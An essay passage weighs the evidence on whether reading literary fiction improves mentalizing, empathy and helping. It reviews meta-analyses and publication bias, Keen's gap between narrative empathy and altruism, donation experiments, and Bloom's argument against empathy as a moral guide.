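FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists four failed replications, one mixed result and one success. The success and one of the failures come from the two analyses of the Dutch group's data. If reading a few pages of Munro does help people tell what others are thinking or feeling from their faces, the effect is probably much smaller than the 2013 results suggested.

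### How small a small effect is

Most of these experiments could not have settled the question alone. Researchers therefore combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise studies. Because the studies use different tests, researchers first convert the results to a common scale, usually the effect size g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a small correction for small samples. In van Kuijk and colleagues' experiment, the two groups averaged 27.62 and 26.26 on the eye test before any adjustment, and the standard deviation was about 4.3, so g was 1.36 / 4.3, or about 0.3.

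In the largest meta-analysis of such experiments, the average effect was g = 0.14, which would be about 0.6 of a point out of 36 on the eye test. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen member of a comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 as statistically significant. The middle half of the fiction groups in the meta-analysis had roughly 30 to 79 people. With a typical group size of about 50, an experiment would detect an effect of 0.14 only 11% of the time.

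Small experiments also overestimate the effect when they find a significant one. With 50 people in each group, a difference has to reach about g = 0.4 to be significant, which is nearly three times 0.14. If the true effect is 0.14, every significant result from an experiment of that size is a large overestimate. A journal that preferred significant results would publish many overestimates, even if every researcher were honest.

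### What the meta-analyses found

In 2017, the psychologists Micah Mumper and Richard Gerrig published a meta-analysis of 30 studies that compared how much fiction people had read with their social skills. The correlation was .07 for empathy and .21 for mentalizing, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For nonfiction, the correlations were .05 and .09. A year later, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (2018). They found that reading fiction improved social cognition by about 0.15 standard deviations (g = 0.15) compared with reading nonfiction or nothing, and saw no sign that unpublished failures were distorting the result.

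*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) repeated both analyses with several times as many studies. Currie now cites this meta-analysis as evidence of small benefits. The team registered their methods in advance, searched nearly 33,000 database entries, and asked researchers and mailing lists for unpublished work. They included 70 experiments, in which 5,640 people read fiction and 5,532 did something else, and 114 studies of lifetime reading covering 30,503 people.

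The overall effect in the experiments was g = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, of 0.06 to 0.21. The overall correlation with lifetime reading was .16. The results varied with what the studies measured:

| Outcome | Experiments: g (95% interval) | Lifetime reading: r |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) | .11 |
| Mentalizing | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | .09 |
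| Moral cognition | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) | .08 |
| Judgments of outgroups | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | .10 |
| Knowledge | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.32) | – |
| General cognitive ability | – | .26 |
| Verbal ability | – | .43 |

Wimmer and colleagues use "empathy" in this table for anything that helps people share or understand others' emotions, which is broader than the affective empathy that Bloom attacks. They include the eye test, although most researchers treat it as a measure of mentalizing. Many of the other empathy scores come from questionnaires in which people rate their own tendencies, such as how concerned they feel for others. The figure of 0.16 therefore mixes several abilities, some of which involve no shared feeling, so we cannot tell from it whether reading makes people feel more of what others feel.

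Moral cognition, which covers tasks such as judging how permissible it is to cause harm by accident, is the outcome in the table that bears most directly on conduct. Its interval in the experiments includes zero, and it was the only outcome whose correlation with lifetime reading was not distinguishable from zero. Wimmer and colleagues find this surprising, because many philosophers think moral judgment depends largely on emotion, in which case anything that raised empathy ought to affect it. However, the experiments did not establish that the effect on moral cognition was smaller than the effect on mentalizing, since none of the differences between outcomes was significant. A small moral benefit is possible, but nobody has yet shown one. Someone could also do well on all of these tests without ever helping anyone, so experiments that measure helping or donating matter separately.

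Fiction's estimated effect on how readers judge outgroups (groups they don't belong to) is the same as the overall average, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a substantial benefit. In some experiments, reading fiction reduced prejudice, for example against Arab Muslims, though Goffin and Friend (2022), cited by Wimmer and colleagues, argue that other stories may increase it.

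The size of the effect also depended on what the comparison group did. It was 0.23 when they read nothing but only 0.10 when they read nonfiction. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from reading of any kind, which is relevant to Posner's objection that people can learn about each other in other ways. Fiction still had a small advantage over nonfiction, and the effect was largest, 0.31, when the comparison group watched fiction on a screen. That figure might support Nussbaum's ranking of the novel above film, but it comes from only 14 of the 371 results, and Wimmer and colleagues advise caution about it.

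### The studies that stayed in the drawer

Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked, and journals are more likely to accept it. The resulting distortion is called publication bias. In Wimmer and colleagues' data, the 50 published experiments had an average effect of 0.18, while the 20 unpublished ones had an average of 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero. If the true effect were 0.04, an experiment would need nearly 10,000 people per group to detect it reliably.

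The evidence of bias is not decisive. The difference between published and unpublished experiments just missed statistical significance, and less precise studies did not report significantly larger effects. The published results also had the distribution one would expect if at least some of the effects were real. But that last test is meant to detect whether researchers adjusted their analyses until something became significant, and it cannot detect experiments that nobody published. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that such experiments remain a concern, and the average of 0.14 may well be somewhat too high.

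They also say the meta-analysis may have underestimated some effects, because it used only the second test from experiments that tested people both before and after reading.

Only about 20% of the results in the experiments, and 11% in the lifetime studies, concerned undesirable effects, such as contempt for autistic people or unrealistic beliefs about romance. Wimmer and colleagues also had to exclude the experiments on false beliefs from fiction, including those by Appel and Richter and by Marsh and Fazio, because these lacked a comparison group who read no fiction. The exclusion was reasonable, but it left the clearest evidence of fiction misleading its readers out of the average. The analysis would have detected a fall in empathy but mostly missed a rise in false or prejudiced beliefs.

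A newer review, Chang's (2026) *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, is more hopeful, with an overall effect of g = 0.23 and an interval of 0.11 to 0.35. This interval overlaps with Wimmer and colleagues', so the two reviews do not contradict each other, but Chang's estimate deserves less weight. It draws on only 14 results from 12 studies, compared with 371 results from 70 experiments in the other review, and a few chance findings can greatly shift an average of so few results. It also combines experiments with correlational studies, which cannot show that reading caused anything. Finally, it includes both literary fiction and "prosocial" texts, such as moral tales for children and health education books. Such texts may well work, but that would be little evidence about novels like *Middlemarch*. Chang concludes that the gains are modest, depend on the circumstances, and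 show up more in mentalizing than in shared feeling or kind behavior.

### Priming or practice

If a short story does make people slightly better at reading faces for the next half hour, the explanation could be priming or practice. In priming, doing one task makes a related task easier for a while. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes wondering what Munro's characters feel is already thinking about feelings when the photographs appear. If the explanation is practice, reading strengthens a skill that she will still have next month. Only practice would give a teacher reason to hope that novels will make her students better at understanding people as adults.

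If practice were responsible, longer texts should help more, but Wimmer and colleagues found no sign of this. However, half of the assignments ran to between 1,500 and 6,000 words, and very few were much longer, although one was about 350,000 words. The differences in length among most of these texts may be too small to show a benefit from practice, so the finding is only weak evidence for priming.

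Defenders of fiction can reply that the traditional claim is about years of reading, which an hour's experiment does not test. Wimmer and colleagues agree that a single text of about 6,000 words is too short to produce lasting changes. But someone who accepts this reply can't also cite Kidd and Castano, whose positive results also came from short experiments, as evidence that schools should teach novels.

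The main weakness of the remaining studies, those of lifetime reading, is that they cannot show whether reading improves social understanding. Causation may be reversed, with people who understand others well enjoying novels more and so reading more of them. Or a third factor, such as education, may lead people both to read more and to do better on tests of social understanding. Wimmer and colleagues used correlations that did not adjust for such factors.

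Their results give some reason to suspect one. Lifetime reading was related to verbal ability about four times as strongly as to social skills, whereas the link to social skills should be the stronger one if novels mainly taught people about people. Since the eye test depends partly on vocabulary, some of the link between reading and social understanding may really be a link between reading and vocabulary. Fiction did have a higher correlation than nonfiction overall, .16 against .09, which favors the defenders because a general love of reading would not explain the difference. But an interest in other people might explain it, since it could lead someone both to choose novels over nonfiction and to notice what her friends are feeling.

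The lifetime correlations also seem too small for reading to be working as practice. If reading and test scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of .09 means that the better-read half of the population outscores the other half on mentalizing by about 0.14 standard deviations. For empathy, with a correlation of .11, the gap is about 0.18. These gaps are almost the same size as the effects of a single short story in the experiments. If each story added even a little to a lasting skill, the gap between people who have read hundreds of novels and people who have read a few should be much larger.

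Counting how many authors' names a person recognizes is a crude measure of her reading, and the social tests are not very reliable, so the true correlations are probably higher than the observed ones. Mumper and Gerrig's figure of .21 for mentalizing would imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between heavier and lighter readers. Social skill may also improve with the first few dozen novels and then level off, in which case nearly everyone who went to school has already had most of the benefit.

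An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to read either novels or history and biography for a year, then testing them some weeks after they finished. It would need about 800 people in each group at the end to detect an effect of 0.14, and more at the start because many would drop out. Those who gave up on the novels would probably differ from those who gave up on the history and biography, so the researchers would have to test the dropouts too.

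## Keen on the gap between feeling for characters and helping people

Even if novels make people slightly better at judging what others feel, those people might still help nobody. Suzanne Keen examined this gap in an essay, *A Theory of Narrative Empathy* (2006), and a book, *Empathy and the Novel* (2007). She does not dispute that novels move people. Her theory covers how novelists arouse empathy, for instance by showing a character's thoughts, and how they draw on their own empathy when they invent characters.

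### What Keen claims

Keen finds the case that reading novels leads to altruism inconclusive, and thinks defenders of novels have exaggerated it. In her later handbook entry, she restates this as a claim about frequency: narrative empathy "does not often lead to documented altruistic action". "Often" allows for exceptions, so *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is not a counterexample. "Documented" weakens the claim further, since people who visit a lonely neighbor after finishing a novel seldom record why they went. The shortage of records is poor evidence that such visits are rare, but anyone confident about them must be relying on something other than records.

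Even a rare effect could matter. If one reader in a thousand gave time or money because of a novel, a book with a million readers would lead to a thousand such acts. But a teacher who assigned the book to thirty students a year might do so for three decades before seeing one such act.

The literary scholar Patrick Colm Hogan objected in 2010 that Keen was holding narrative empathy to an unreasonably high standard of "moral heroism". Keen answers that she took the standard from the people she criticizes, including Nussbaum, who thinks novels form good citizens of the world, and the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who connects narrative empathy with moral development. Her reply seems fair. In any case, experiments on the question have tested for small acts of help, such as picking up dropped pens or giving a pound when asked.

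### Why readers might feel and not act

Keen explains the gap mainly by the fact that nobody can help a character. A reader who weeps for Stephen Blackpool at the bottom of the mine shaft can't rescue him. In an afterword to a 2022 book on teaching literature about climate change, part of which Miller prints in *The Art and Science of Empathy*, Keen argues that readers feel so much for characters partly because it is safe, since they know a character will never ask them for help. In ordinary life, people have a reason to hold back, because sympathy for a colleague who has lost his job may lead to giving up an evening or lending him money. If she is right, readers' inability to help characters explains both why they feel so strongly and why they do so little about it.

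But many real people are beyond help too. The two children in the newspaper report that made West cry were already dead when she read about them, and nobody can help the mill workers in a history of the 1840s. If the problem with novels is that readers can't help the characters, history has the same problem, and only reports about the living avoid it. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that history would teach kindness better than fiction.

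Personal distress may also help explain the gap, because a reader can escape it by closing the book. Distress over a real person is often harder to escape, since a troubled colleague may be at the next desk again in the morning. A novelist who wants to move readers to act therefore has to make them uncomfortable enough to care but not so uncomfortable that they stop reading, and the right amount differs from reader to reader.

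Readers also differ in whom they feel for. A factory owner might finish *Hard Times* feeling mainly for Bounderby, the mill owner whom Dickens ridicules. Keen holds that no story arouses empathy in all its readers, because they have different temperaments and different relations to the people it describes. She distinguishes "bounded" appeals to members of a particular group, "ambassadorial" appeals to people far from the characters in time, place or culture, and "broadcast" appeals to everyone through experiences all humans share. An appeal of one kind may fail with an audience that needed another. Hamilton College (2019) describes a later article in which Keen studied "empathic inaccuracy", readers' tendency to react emotionally to fiction in divergent and idiosyncratic ways. She avoids blaming authors or readers for this, and argues that literary education often includes an unstated rule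 about what readers ought to feel.

This variety is a problem for anyone who assigns a novel to make readers kinder in a particular way. It also complicates experiments, because a story that makes some readers more generous and others less so may leave the average unchanged.

### The empathy-altruism hypothesis

People who expect narrative empathy to lead to good deeds often rely on the work of the American psychologist C. Daniel Batson. According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern for someone in need (which Batson calls "empathy") produces a motive whose ultimate aim is that person's welfare. On the rival view, people who help others are ultimately trying to benefit themselves, for instance by ending their own distress or avoiding guilt.

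Batson and colleagues tested these views in 1981 by having 44 students watch a woman named Elaine apparently receive electric shocks. Each student had the chance to take her place. Some could leave after watching two of the ten trials, while others would have to watch them all. The researchers led half of the students to believe that Elaine was similar to them, which they expected to increase concern for her. Someone who only wants relief from her own discomfort should leave if she can. Among the students who could leave early, 91% of those who thought Elaine was similar to them offered to take her place, compared with 18% of those who thought she was unlike them. This suggests that the students who thought she was similar wanted to help her, not merely to stop watching.

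Keen observes that some critics assume the hypothesis also applies to characters, and cites Mary-Catherine Harrison's work on Dickens and Elizabeth Gaskell. However, the hypothesis is about empathic concern, which narrative empathy may not produce, and the motive to help the particular person who aroused it. The students who were concerned about Elaine could help her. A reader who longs for Blackpool's rescue can't rescue him by giving to a hardship fund, and the hypothesis does not imply that she will want to give. Even if the hypothesis is entirely true of real people, that wouldn't show that feeling for characters leads readers to help the staff of the warehouse across town.

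Batson and colleagues came closer to testing that step in 2002. Students listened to an interview with a man convicted of using and dealing heroin, then recommended how much of their student senate's money should go to an agency that helped addicts but would not help him. Students whom the researchers induced to feel empathy for the man recommended giving more, so concern for one person can extend to others like him. When the researchers presented him as fictional, the effect was in the same direction but only marginally significant. These results are encouraging for defenders of fiction, although the students were not giving their own money.

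### Dropped pens and donated euros

In *Transportation into a story increases empathy, prosocial behavior, and perceptual bias toward fearful expressions* (2012), the psychologist Dan Johnson reports two studies of whether people who had read a short story would then help someone. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2011), the story was meant to arouse compassion and give an example of helping. Soon after people had read it, an experimenter dropped six pens, apparently by accident. Readers who had been more absorbed in the story, and those who felt more affective empathy after it, were more likely to help pick them up. In the second study, affective empathy was again associated with helping, even after Johnson controlled for people's usual empathy and their tendency to become absorbed in stories.

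These are observations of real behavior, which is rare in this field. But they compare more and less absorbed readers of the same story, so they don't show that reading it made anyone help who otherwise wouldn't have. A considerate person might both read attentively, because the experimenter asked her to, and pick up the pens. The story also included an example of helping, which readers may simply have copied. Finally, the experimenter was in the room with an obvious and trivial need, which is very different from the situation that worries Keen, in which the reader puts down the book and nobody is there.

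In Johnson's second study, readers who felt more empathy in response to the story were also worse at recognizing fearful expressions, because they were biased toward seeing fear in faces. They may have felt more for other people while judging their feelings less accurately.

Stansfield and Bunce, in *Empathy and Reading Fiction* (2014), also found that people who felt more affective empathy during a story tended to help more. But they studied only 33 people, and a significant correlation in so small a group is probably an overestimate.

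The Dutch researcher Eva Koopman measured donations instead. She published the study in 2015 as *Empathic reactions after reading*, and gives fuller results in her dissertation, *Reading Suffering*. The 210 students in the study each read two texts of about 1,500 words, a week apart, one about depression and one about the death of a child. Forty read expository texts, which explained the subject without telling a story, 84 read life stories by little-known authors, and 86 read literary narratives by prize-winning authors. Koopman paid each student ten euros and invited them to give some of it to a charity for people with depression, a charity for bereaved parents, or both.

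Only 31 of the 210 readers gave anything. Fourteen readers of the life stories gave to the depression charity (17%), compared with six readers of the literary narratives (7%) and one reader of the expository texts (2.5%). These differences were statistically significant. For the bereaved parents' charity, the numbers were fourteen, ten and three, and the differences were not significant. Koopman warns that so few donations call for caution. One more donor to the depression charity among the literary readers would have made the difference between life stories and literary narratives non-significant.

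If the result holds up, it is evidence in favor of stories but not of literary fiction. The texts that Koopman's panel of literature students had judged more original did worse. It also didn't matter whether she told readers that the narratives were fictional or based on true events. Eleven of those told they were fictional gave to the depression charity, as did nine of the others. If Keen's main explanation were right, we would expect a difference, since only a fictional sufferer is certain never to need anything. But this is a weak test of that explanation, because many readers believed the stories were true whatever Koopman had told them, and neither charity was collecting for the person in the story.

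Her results on feeling support the defenders less than her result on stories does. Among students who had read about depression just before the chance to donate, those who gave had been more absorbed in the text than those who did not, but they had not felt significantly more sympathy or empathy for its main character. For the texts about grief, no feeling during reading predicted giving. Having had depression, or being close to someone who had, did predict gifts to the depression charity. It multiplied the odds of giving by about 4.6, compared with about 3.1 for reading a life story.

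Distress did not clearly drive people away either. The life story about depression upset readers more than the literary one did, and its readers gave more, but donors had been no more upset than non-donors. Keen is surely right that some readers close a book because it is too painful, but experiments like this one will tend to miss those readers because participants are paid to finish the 1,500 words.

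### Four experiments about a suffering animal

Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour*, ran larger, preregistered experiments to follow up Polish studies by Wojciech Małecki and colleagues. The Polish studies had found that people cared more about animal welfare after reading an extract from a novel in which people abuse a monkey. In one of those studies, the effect was still present a week later among 62 readers. Further studies found no effect after two months, in a sample of 410, and no effect on prosocial behavior immediately after reading.

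Petterson and colleagues used an English translation of the same extract, about a capuchin monkey named Clotho. In most of the experiments they softened it, replacing burns and electric shocks with shouting and loud noises. After reading, people answered questions about animal welfare and said whether they would give £1 of their payment to an animal charity. In the first experiment the payment was only about £1.50, so donating meant giving up most of a small sum.

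| Experiment | People | What they read | Concern for animal welfare | Willingness to give £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 363 | Fiction about a monkey, a true story about a monkey, or facts about monkeys | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 1b | 121, compared with the groups in 1a | An article about dark matter | Higher after the fiction | Higher after the fiction, by about 14 percentage points |
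| 2 | 184 | The original, more violent fiction, or nonfiction unrelated to animals | No significant difference | Lower after the fiction, by about 15 points |
| 3 | 290 | Fiction or a true story, about a monkey or a lizard | Higher after the fiction | No significant difference (about 3 points) |

(The percentage-point gaps follow from the rank statistics that Petterson and colleagues report.)

Willingness to give rose in only one of the four experiments, and there the true story about a monkey raised it as much as fiction did, by about 15 points compared with the article on dark matter. Perhaps people are more willing to give to an animal charity just after reading a story about an animal in trouble, whoever wrote it and whether or not it happened. Facts about monkeys' habitat, size and diet made no significant difference.

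In the first experiment, which comes closest to showing Keen's gap directly, the fiction led readers to imagine being in the position of the monkey Clotho without making them noticeably more concerned about animals in general. When asked whether they had imagined being in her position, readers of the fiction averaged 5.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.21 for the true story and 4.79 for the facts. But their concern for animals in general averaged 6.10, compared with 6.05 and 5.93, and those differences were not significant. However, the British participants already cared a good deal about animals, so there was little room for their concern to increase.

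In the third experiment, readers of fiction about either animal did express more concern for monkeys, lizards, animals generally, and even nature. A further analysis suggested that this happened because they had imagined themselves more fully in the animal's place. Yet they were not significantly more willing to give up a pound. This gap differs from the one in the first experiment, because here readers' attitudes to real animals had changed without a matching change in behavior. That should worry people who measure attitudes after reading and infer that readers will act on them.

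Petterson and colleagues conclude that a short piece of narrative fiction is not enough to affect prosocial behavior toward animals. That is a reasonable summary of mixed results, but the experiments could easily have missed a small effect. With 145 people in each group, the third experiment would usually have missed a difference of five percentage points, which would be valuable to a charity that sent a story to a million people.

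### Whether feeling can take the place of helping

The lower willingness to give after the violent story is the strangest of these results, but Currie had already considered how something like it might happen. In his 2016 essay *Does fiction make us less empathic?*, which he summarizes in *Papers on learning from fiction*, he suggests several ways that fiction may discourage empathy or the prosocial behavior we expect from it. One is moral self-licensing, in which people who feel they have already been good allow themselves to be less good afterwards. For example, a man who has wept over *Hard Times* may feel that he has proved his compassion, and so walk past a collecting tin without feeling guilty.

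The idea is plausible, but the evidence for licensing has weakened. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed the published evidence using two methods of correcting for publication bias. One method gave an effect of about 0.18 and the other gave roughly zero. In the standard experiments, people do a good deed, remember one, or describe themselves in flattering terms, but readers may not consider feeling sorry for a character a good deed.

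The violent story doesn't provide much support either. Petterson and colleagues did not measure whether its readers felt pleased with themselves, and after reading about someone burning a monkey with a cigarette, they may have been too upset or disgusted to think about charities. The result could also be due to chance, since the softened version had the opposite effect when the team compared it with an unrelated article. Currie asks defenders of fiction for evidence that its benefits are real, and by that standard licensing by fiction is only a conjecture.

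### Slow effects, discussion and teaching

Five minutes with Clotho is far less than the years of reading that defenders of novels have in mind. In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a longer period of reading. They randomly assigned young adults to read fiction, nonfiction, or nothing for pleasure. The two reading groups were to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or 15 hours in total. The fiction included literary classics, and the nonfiction covered subjects such as natural science and said little about people.

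Among the 210 participants with complete results, the fiction readers did no better than either of the other groups on mentalizing, empathy or social functioning, which includes loneliness and the size of people's social networks. The nonfiction readers did better on empathy than those who read nothing for pleasure. If novels improve people by giving them practice with other minds, 15 hours of novels should help at least slightly more than 15 hours of natural science. But the researchers had aimed for 300 people and call their sample modest. They also allow that any benefits may need much longer exposure or depend on how a reader engages with the book.

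The researchers had also planned to measure helping by dropping pencils, but they lacked data for 36% of these participants and left the test out of their analysis. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether a month of reading novels makes people more helpful, even though it was unusually long.

Other researchers have followed readers over time without assigning them books. Dodell-Feder and colleagues cite one study in which fiction reading was associated with later helping in adults, and another in which reading for pleasure was associated with later prosocial behavior in children. The reading came first, which is some evidence that it contributed to the behavior, but attentive parents, for example, could still explain both the children's reading and their kindness.

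The philosopher James Young is more optimistic. In *Literary Fiction and the Cultivation of Virtue* (2019), he agrees with the skeptics that the question is empirical, but thinks the evidence supports the claim that literary fiction makes people more virtuous. He identifies three ways this could happen: readers imagine themselves in characters' lives and become more empathetic, they reflect on themselves, or they copy characters' helpful behavior. Copying is the most interesting reply to Keen because it doesn't require readers to feel anything for the character. It would also explain Johnson's dropped-pen result well. However, it depends on the characters behaving well, and those in literary fiction often don't. The experiments on animal welfare and the four-week trial, which came after Young's paper, also make his reading of the evidence harder to sustain.

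Keen's later work suggests a different reply, that novels need help from people. She told Miller that the good effects we attribute to stories come largely from empathy between people, and that students need someone to guide and inspire them. In her 2022 afterword she writes of novels about the climate, "The books won't do it alone." She praises teachers who add factual accounts to the fiction, ask students to take on roles or other points of view, or send them to look closely at nature before they write haiku about it. Such exercises address the problem that a character can't ask for anything, because a teacher can tell students which real people need help and how to give it.

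There is a little evidence that instructions make a difference. In a 2019 study described by Petterson and colleagues, Małecki and colleagues told some people to read a text about an animal empathetically and others to read it objectively. The first group expressed more concern for animal welfare. That result is about attitudes, though, and the experiment with the lizard showed that people can change their attitudes without giving money.

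If teaching turns feeling into help, it's unclear how much the novel contributes. An inspiring teacher might do as well with a documentary, or by taking the class to meet the people concerned. To find out, researchers would have to give some classes a novel and others a documentary on the same subject, with the same teachers and discussions, and check months later which students had helped.

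## Bloom on empathy as a biased guide

Keen doubts that feeling for characters often leads readers to act. Bloom thinks that feeling what other people feel often does lead us to act, but he objects to the actions it prompts. If he is right, a novel that made its readers more empathetic could make their conduct worse.

### What Bloom opposes

In *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom defines empathy as "the act of coming to experience the world as you think someone else does". He follows Adam Smith, who described how a man imagines himself in another's situation and feels a weaker version of the other's sensations. Bloom attacks this affective empathy only as a guide to moral decisions. He considers mentalizing morally neutral, since con men and torturers need it too. He says he wrote the book because he is for kindness and compassion.

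In a talk about the book, Bloom (2016) compared empathy to a spotlight. He accepts that people are more likely to help whoever it falls on. His complaint is that they point it badly. Set out as premises, the case is:

1. People feel more empathy for those who are near them, like them or attractive.
2. They feel it for one person at a time, so it doesn't grow with the number who suffer.
3. Empathy for a victim can make people cruel to others, especially those they blame for the suffering.
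4. Reasoned compassion suffers less from these faults and can still move people to act.
5. So people should rely on reasoned compassion, and not on empathy, when they decide what to do.

For Bloom, reasoned compassion ("rational compassion" in his book's subtitle) means caring about people and wanting their suffering to end, without feeling it oneself, and then working out how best to help. The fourth premise has to be a comparison because reasoning also goes wrong. Bloom mentions the doctors who experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps, intelligent men who argued themselves into it and would have done better to follow their feelings.

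Bloom also agrees with David Hume that working out the right thing to do doesn't motivate anyone to do it, and he relies on compassion for that motivation. He cites research by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, who worked with the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, as showing that sharing others' pain exhausts people, while compassion invigorates them and leads them to help more. When Bloom's uncle had cancer, he liked the doctors who were calm and clear and did not echo his anxiety. This is good reason to think that compassion lasts longer than empathy, but Bloom's best-known example raises some doubt about whether it is also fairer.

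### The child on the waiting list

The example comes from *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995). Participants learned about Sheri Summers, a dying child on a waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. They could move her to the top of the list, but this would delay treatment for children who had waited longer or needed it more. About a third of the participants asked to stay objective moved her, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

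In the paper's other experiment, participants decided which of two workers would get the better of two tasks. Those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favor that person. Participants who showed favoritism still agreed with the others that it was less fair and less moral, so empathy had apparently changed their behavior without changing their view of what was right. Batson and colleagues conclude that empathy and the desire to be just are independent motives that sometimes cooperate and sometimes conflict. This is a milder criticism than Bloom's, since it treats empathy as one motive among several that can override fairness when it shouldn't.

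A bigger difficulty for Bloom is that what Batson calls empathy is empathic concern, which includes compassion. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, knows of no evidence that sharing another person's feelings produces altruism, except by way of this concern. The 1995 paper's subtitle is "When Compassion and Justice Conflict". So the experiment counts at least as much against compassion, which is Bloom's remedy, as against the shared feeling he wants people to give up. Caring about Sheri without sharing her suffering would not have helped the children she displaced. They needed someone to think about them too, or to stick to the list, so "reasoned compassion" depends mostly on the reasoning.

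### Rokia and the three million

The second premise relies on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one named sufferer than to many described by statistics. In a well-known demonstration, *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. In the first experiment, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

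In another of the experiments, some people saw Rokia's picture together with statistics about the millions of others who were hungry. They gave $1.43, 40% less than the $2.38 given by people who saw only Rokia.

The same paper tested something close to Bloom's remedy, and the results are discouraging for him. In the first experiment, half the people began by reading a short lesson explaining that individuals in trouble move us more than statistics do. These people gave Rokia only $1.36, but they gave the statistical victims $1.26, hardly more than people who had not had the lesson gave them. In the last experiment, people who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much as people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby", and the arithmetic did not increase donations to the statistical victims either. In both experiments, thinking made donors more consistent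 by reducing what they gave Rokia.

Bloom could fairly reply that calculating how far an object travels in 360 seconds isn't moral reasoning and is quite different from comparing charities. Small and colleagues suspect that deliberation could increase giving to people who arouse little sympathy, such as foreigners. But Bloom needs evidence that reasoning leads people to give to the many, and these experiments provide none.

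The effect has since come into doubt. The psychologists Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the work and found no sign of it. According to the replication record in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, whether people in their study read about one child or statistics explained essentially none of the variation in donations, with 0.3% at the upper end of the confidence interval. The figure in the original experiment was about 6%. Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier meta-analysis of 22 experiments, and the average correlation fell to 0.002 after they corrected for publication bias.

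In five studies with 7,996 people, reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) found that details about a single child made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. In the first study, people were asked to help buy Christmas presents for twenty poor children. Those who had seen a picture of one of the children offered an average of $64, compared with $73 from those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

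These replications may have failed because people only said what they would give, whereas the campus donors gave real money. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that hypothetical choices often fail to predict real donations. But this explanation looks weaker after a review by René Bekkers and colleagues, reported by Lake (2026) in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, found that the effect had failed in field experiments too.

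Bloom can therefore no longer rely on the claim that people give more to one than to many. But his second premise requires only that people don't give more to many than to one, and that finding has held up better. When researchers repeated another famous experiment, by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, 1,835 Americans said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give to save either one sick child or eight. They offered about three dollars in either case. Someone who would pay the same for eight lives as for one is ignoring the numbers, although the five-dollar limit prevented the most generous people from giving more for eight.

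But people ignored the number of children whether or not the children had names and faces. If empathy caused this insensitivity, it should have been worse when the children were identified. Perhaps people just have a sum in mind for a good cause. In that case they ignore numbers whenever they give to charity, and giving up empathy wouldn't change that.

The same experiment gave more support to Bloom's first premise. Participants offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less to named children described as Russian than to those described as American. Bloom's other evidence for this premise includes a brain-imaging study in which male soccer fans showed less empathy for a man receiving shocks if he supported the opposing team. The preference for one's own side is now a much safer basis for his argument than the preference for one victim over many.

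### Anger on a victim's behalf

Bloom's third premise is the most surprising, since people usually think of cruelty as a lack of empathy. He points out that people who want a war, or want to turn a country against immigrants, tell stories about victims. The audience feels for the victims and then wants to hurt someone. Stories about the rape of white women often preceded lynchings in the American South.

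A laboratory version is the hot-sauce study that Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin published in 2014. Participants read about a student who was short of money and competing with a stranger for a cash prize, then chose how much hot sauce the stranger would have to swallow. When the student was distressed about her finances, feeling for her led some participants to choose more. The stranger had done nothing wrong, so this was not an excess of justified anger. However, the increase depended on which version of a hormone-receptor gene a participant had, and findings about single gene variants in samples of this size (162 people) have often failed to replicate. The study is therefore weak evidence that empathy makes people in general more aggressive.

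Bloom's own experiment is closer to politics. He and his colleagues told people about an invented atrocity in Egypt or Kenya, in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists, and asked what the American government should do. The options ranged from doing nothing to negotiation, air strikes and a ground invasion. More empathetic people favored harsher responses. This is a correlation, and people who feel a lot for victims may simply take an atrocity more seriously. Compassion could have the same effect, since anyone who cares about the journalists has a reason to want their killers stopped. To show that empathy specifically is to blame, researchers would have to compare it with compassion for the same victims.

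### How a novel could pass on the bias

None of this is yet an argument about fiction. In the 2016 talk, Bloom speaks warmly of novels and films. He thinks empathy is central to the pleasure they give, even when the character is a gangster like Tony Soprano, and he does not object to empathy as a pleasure.

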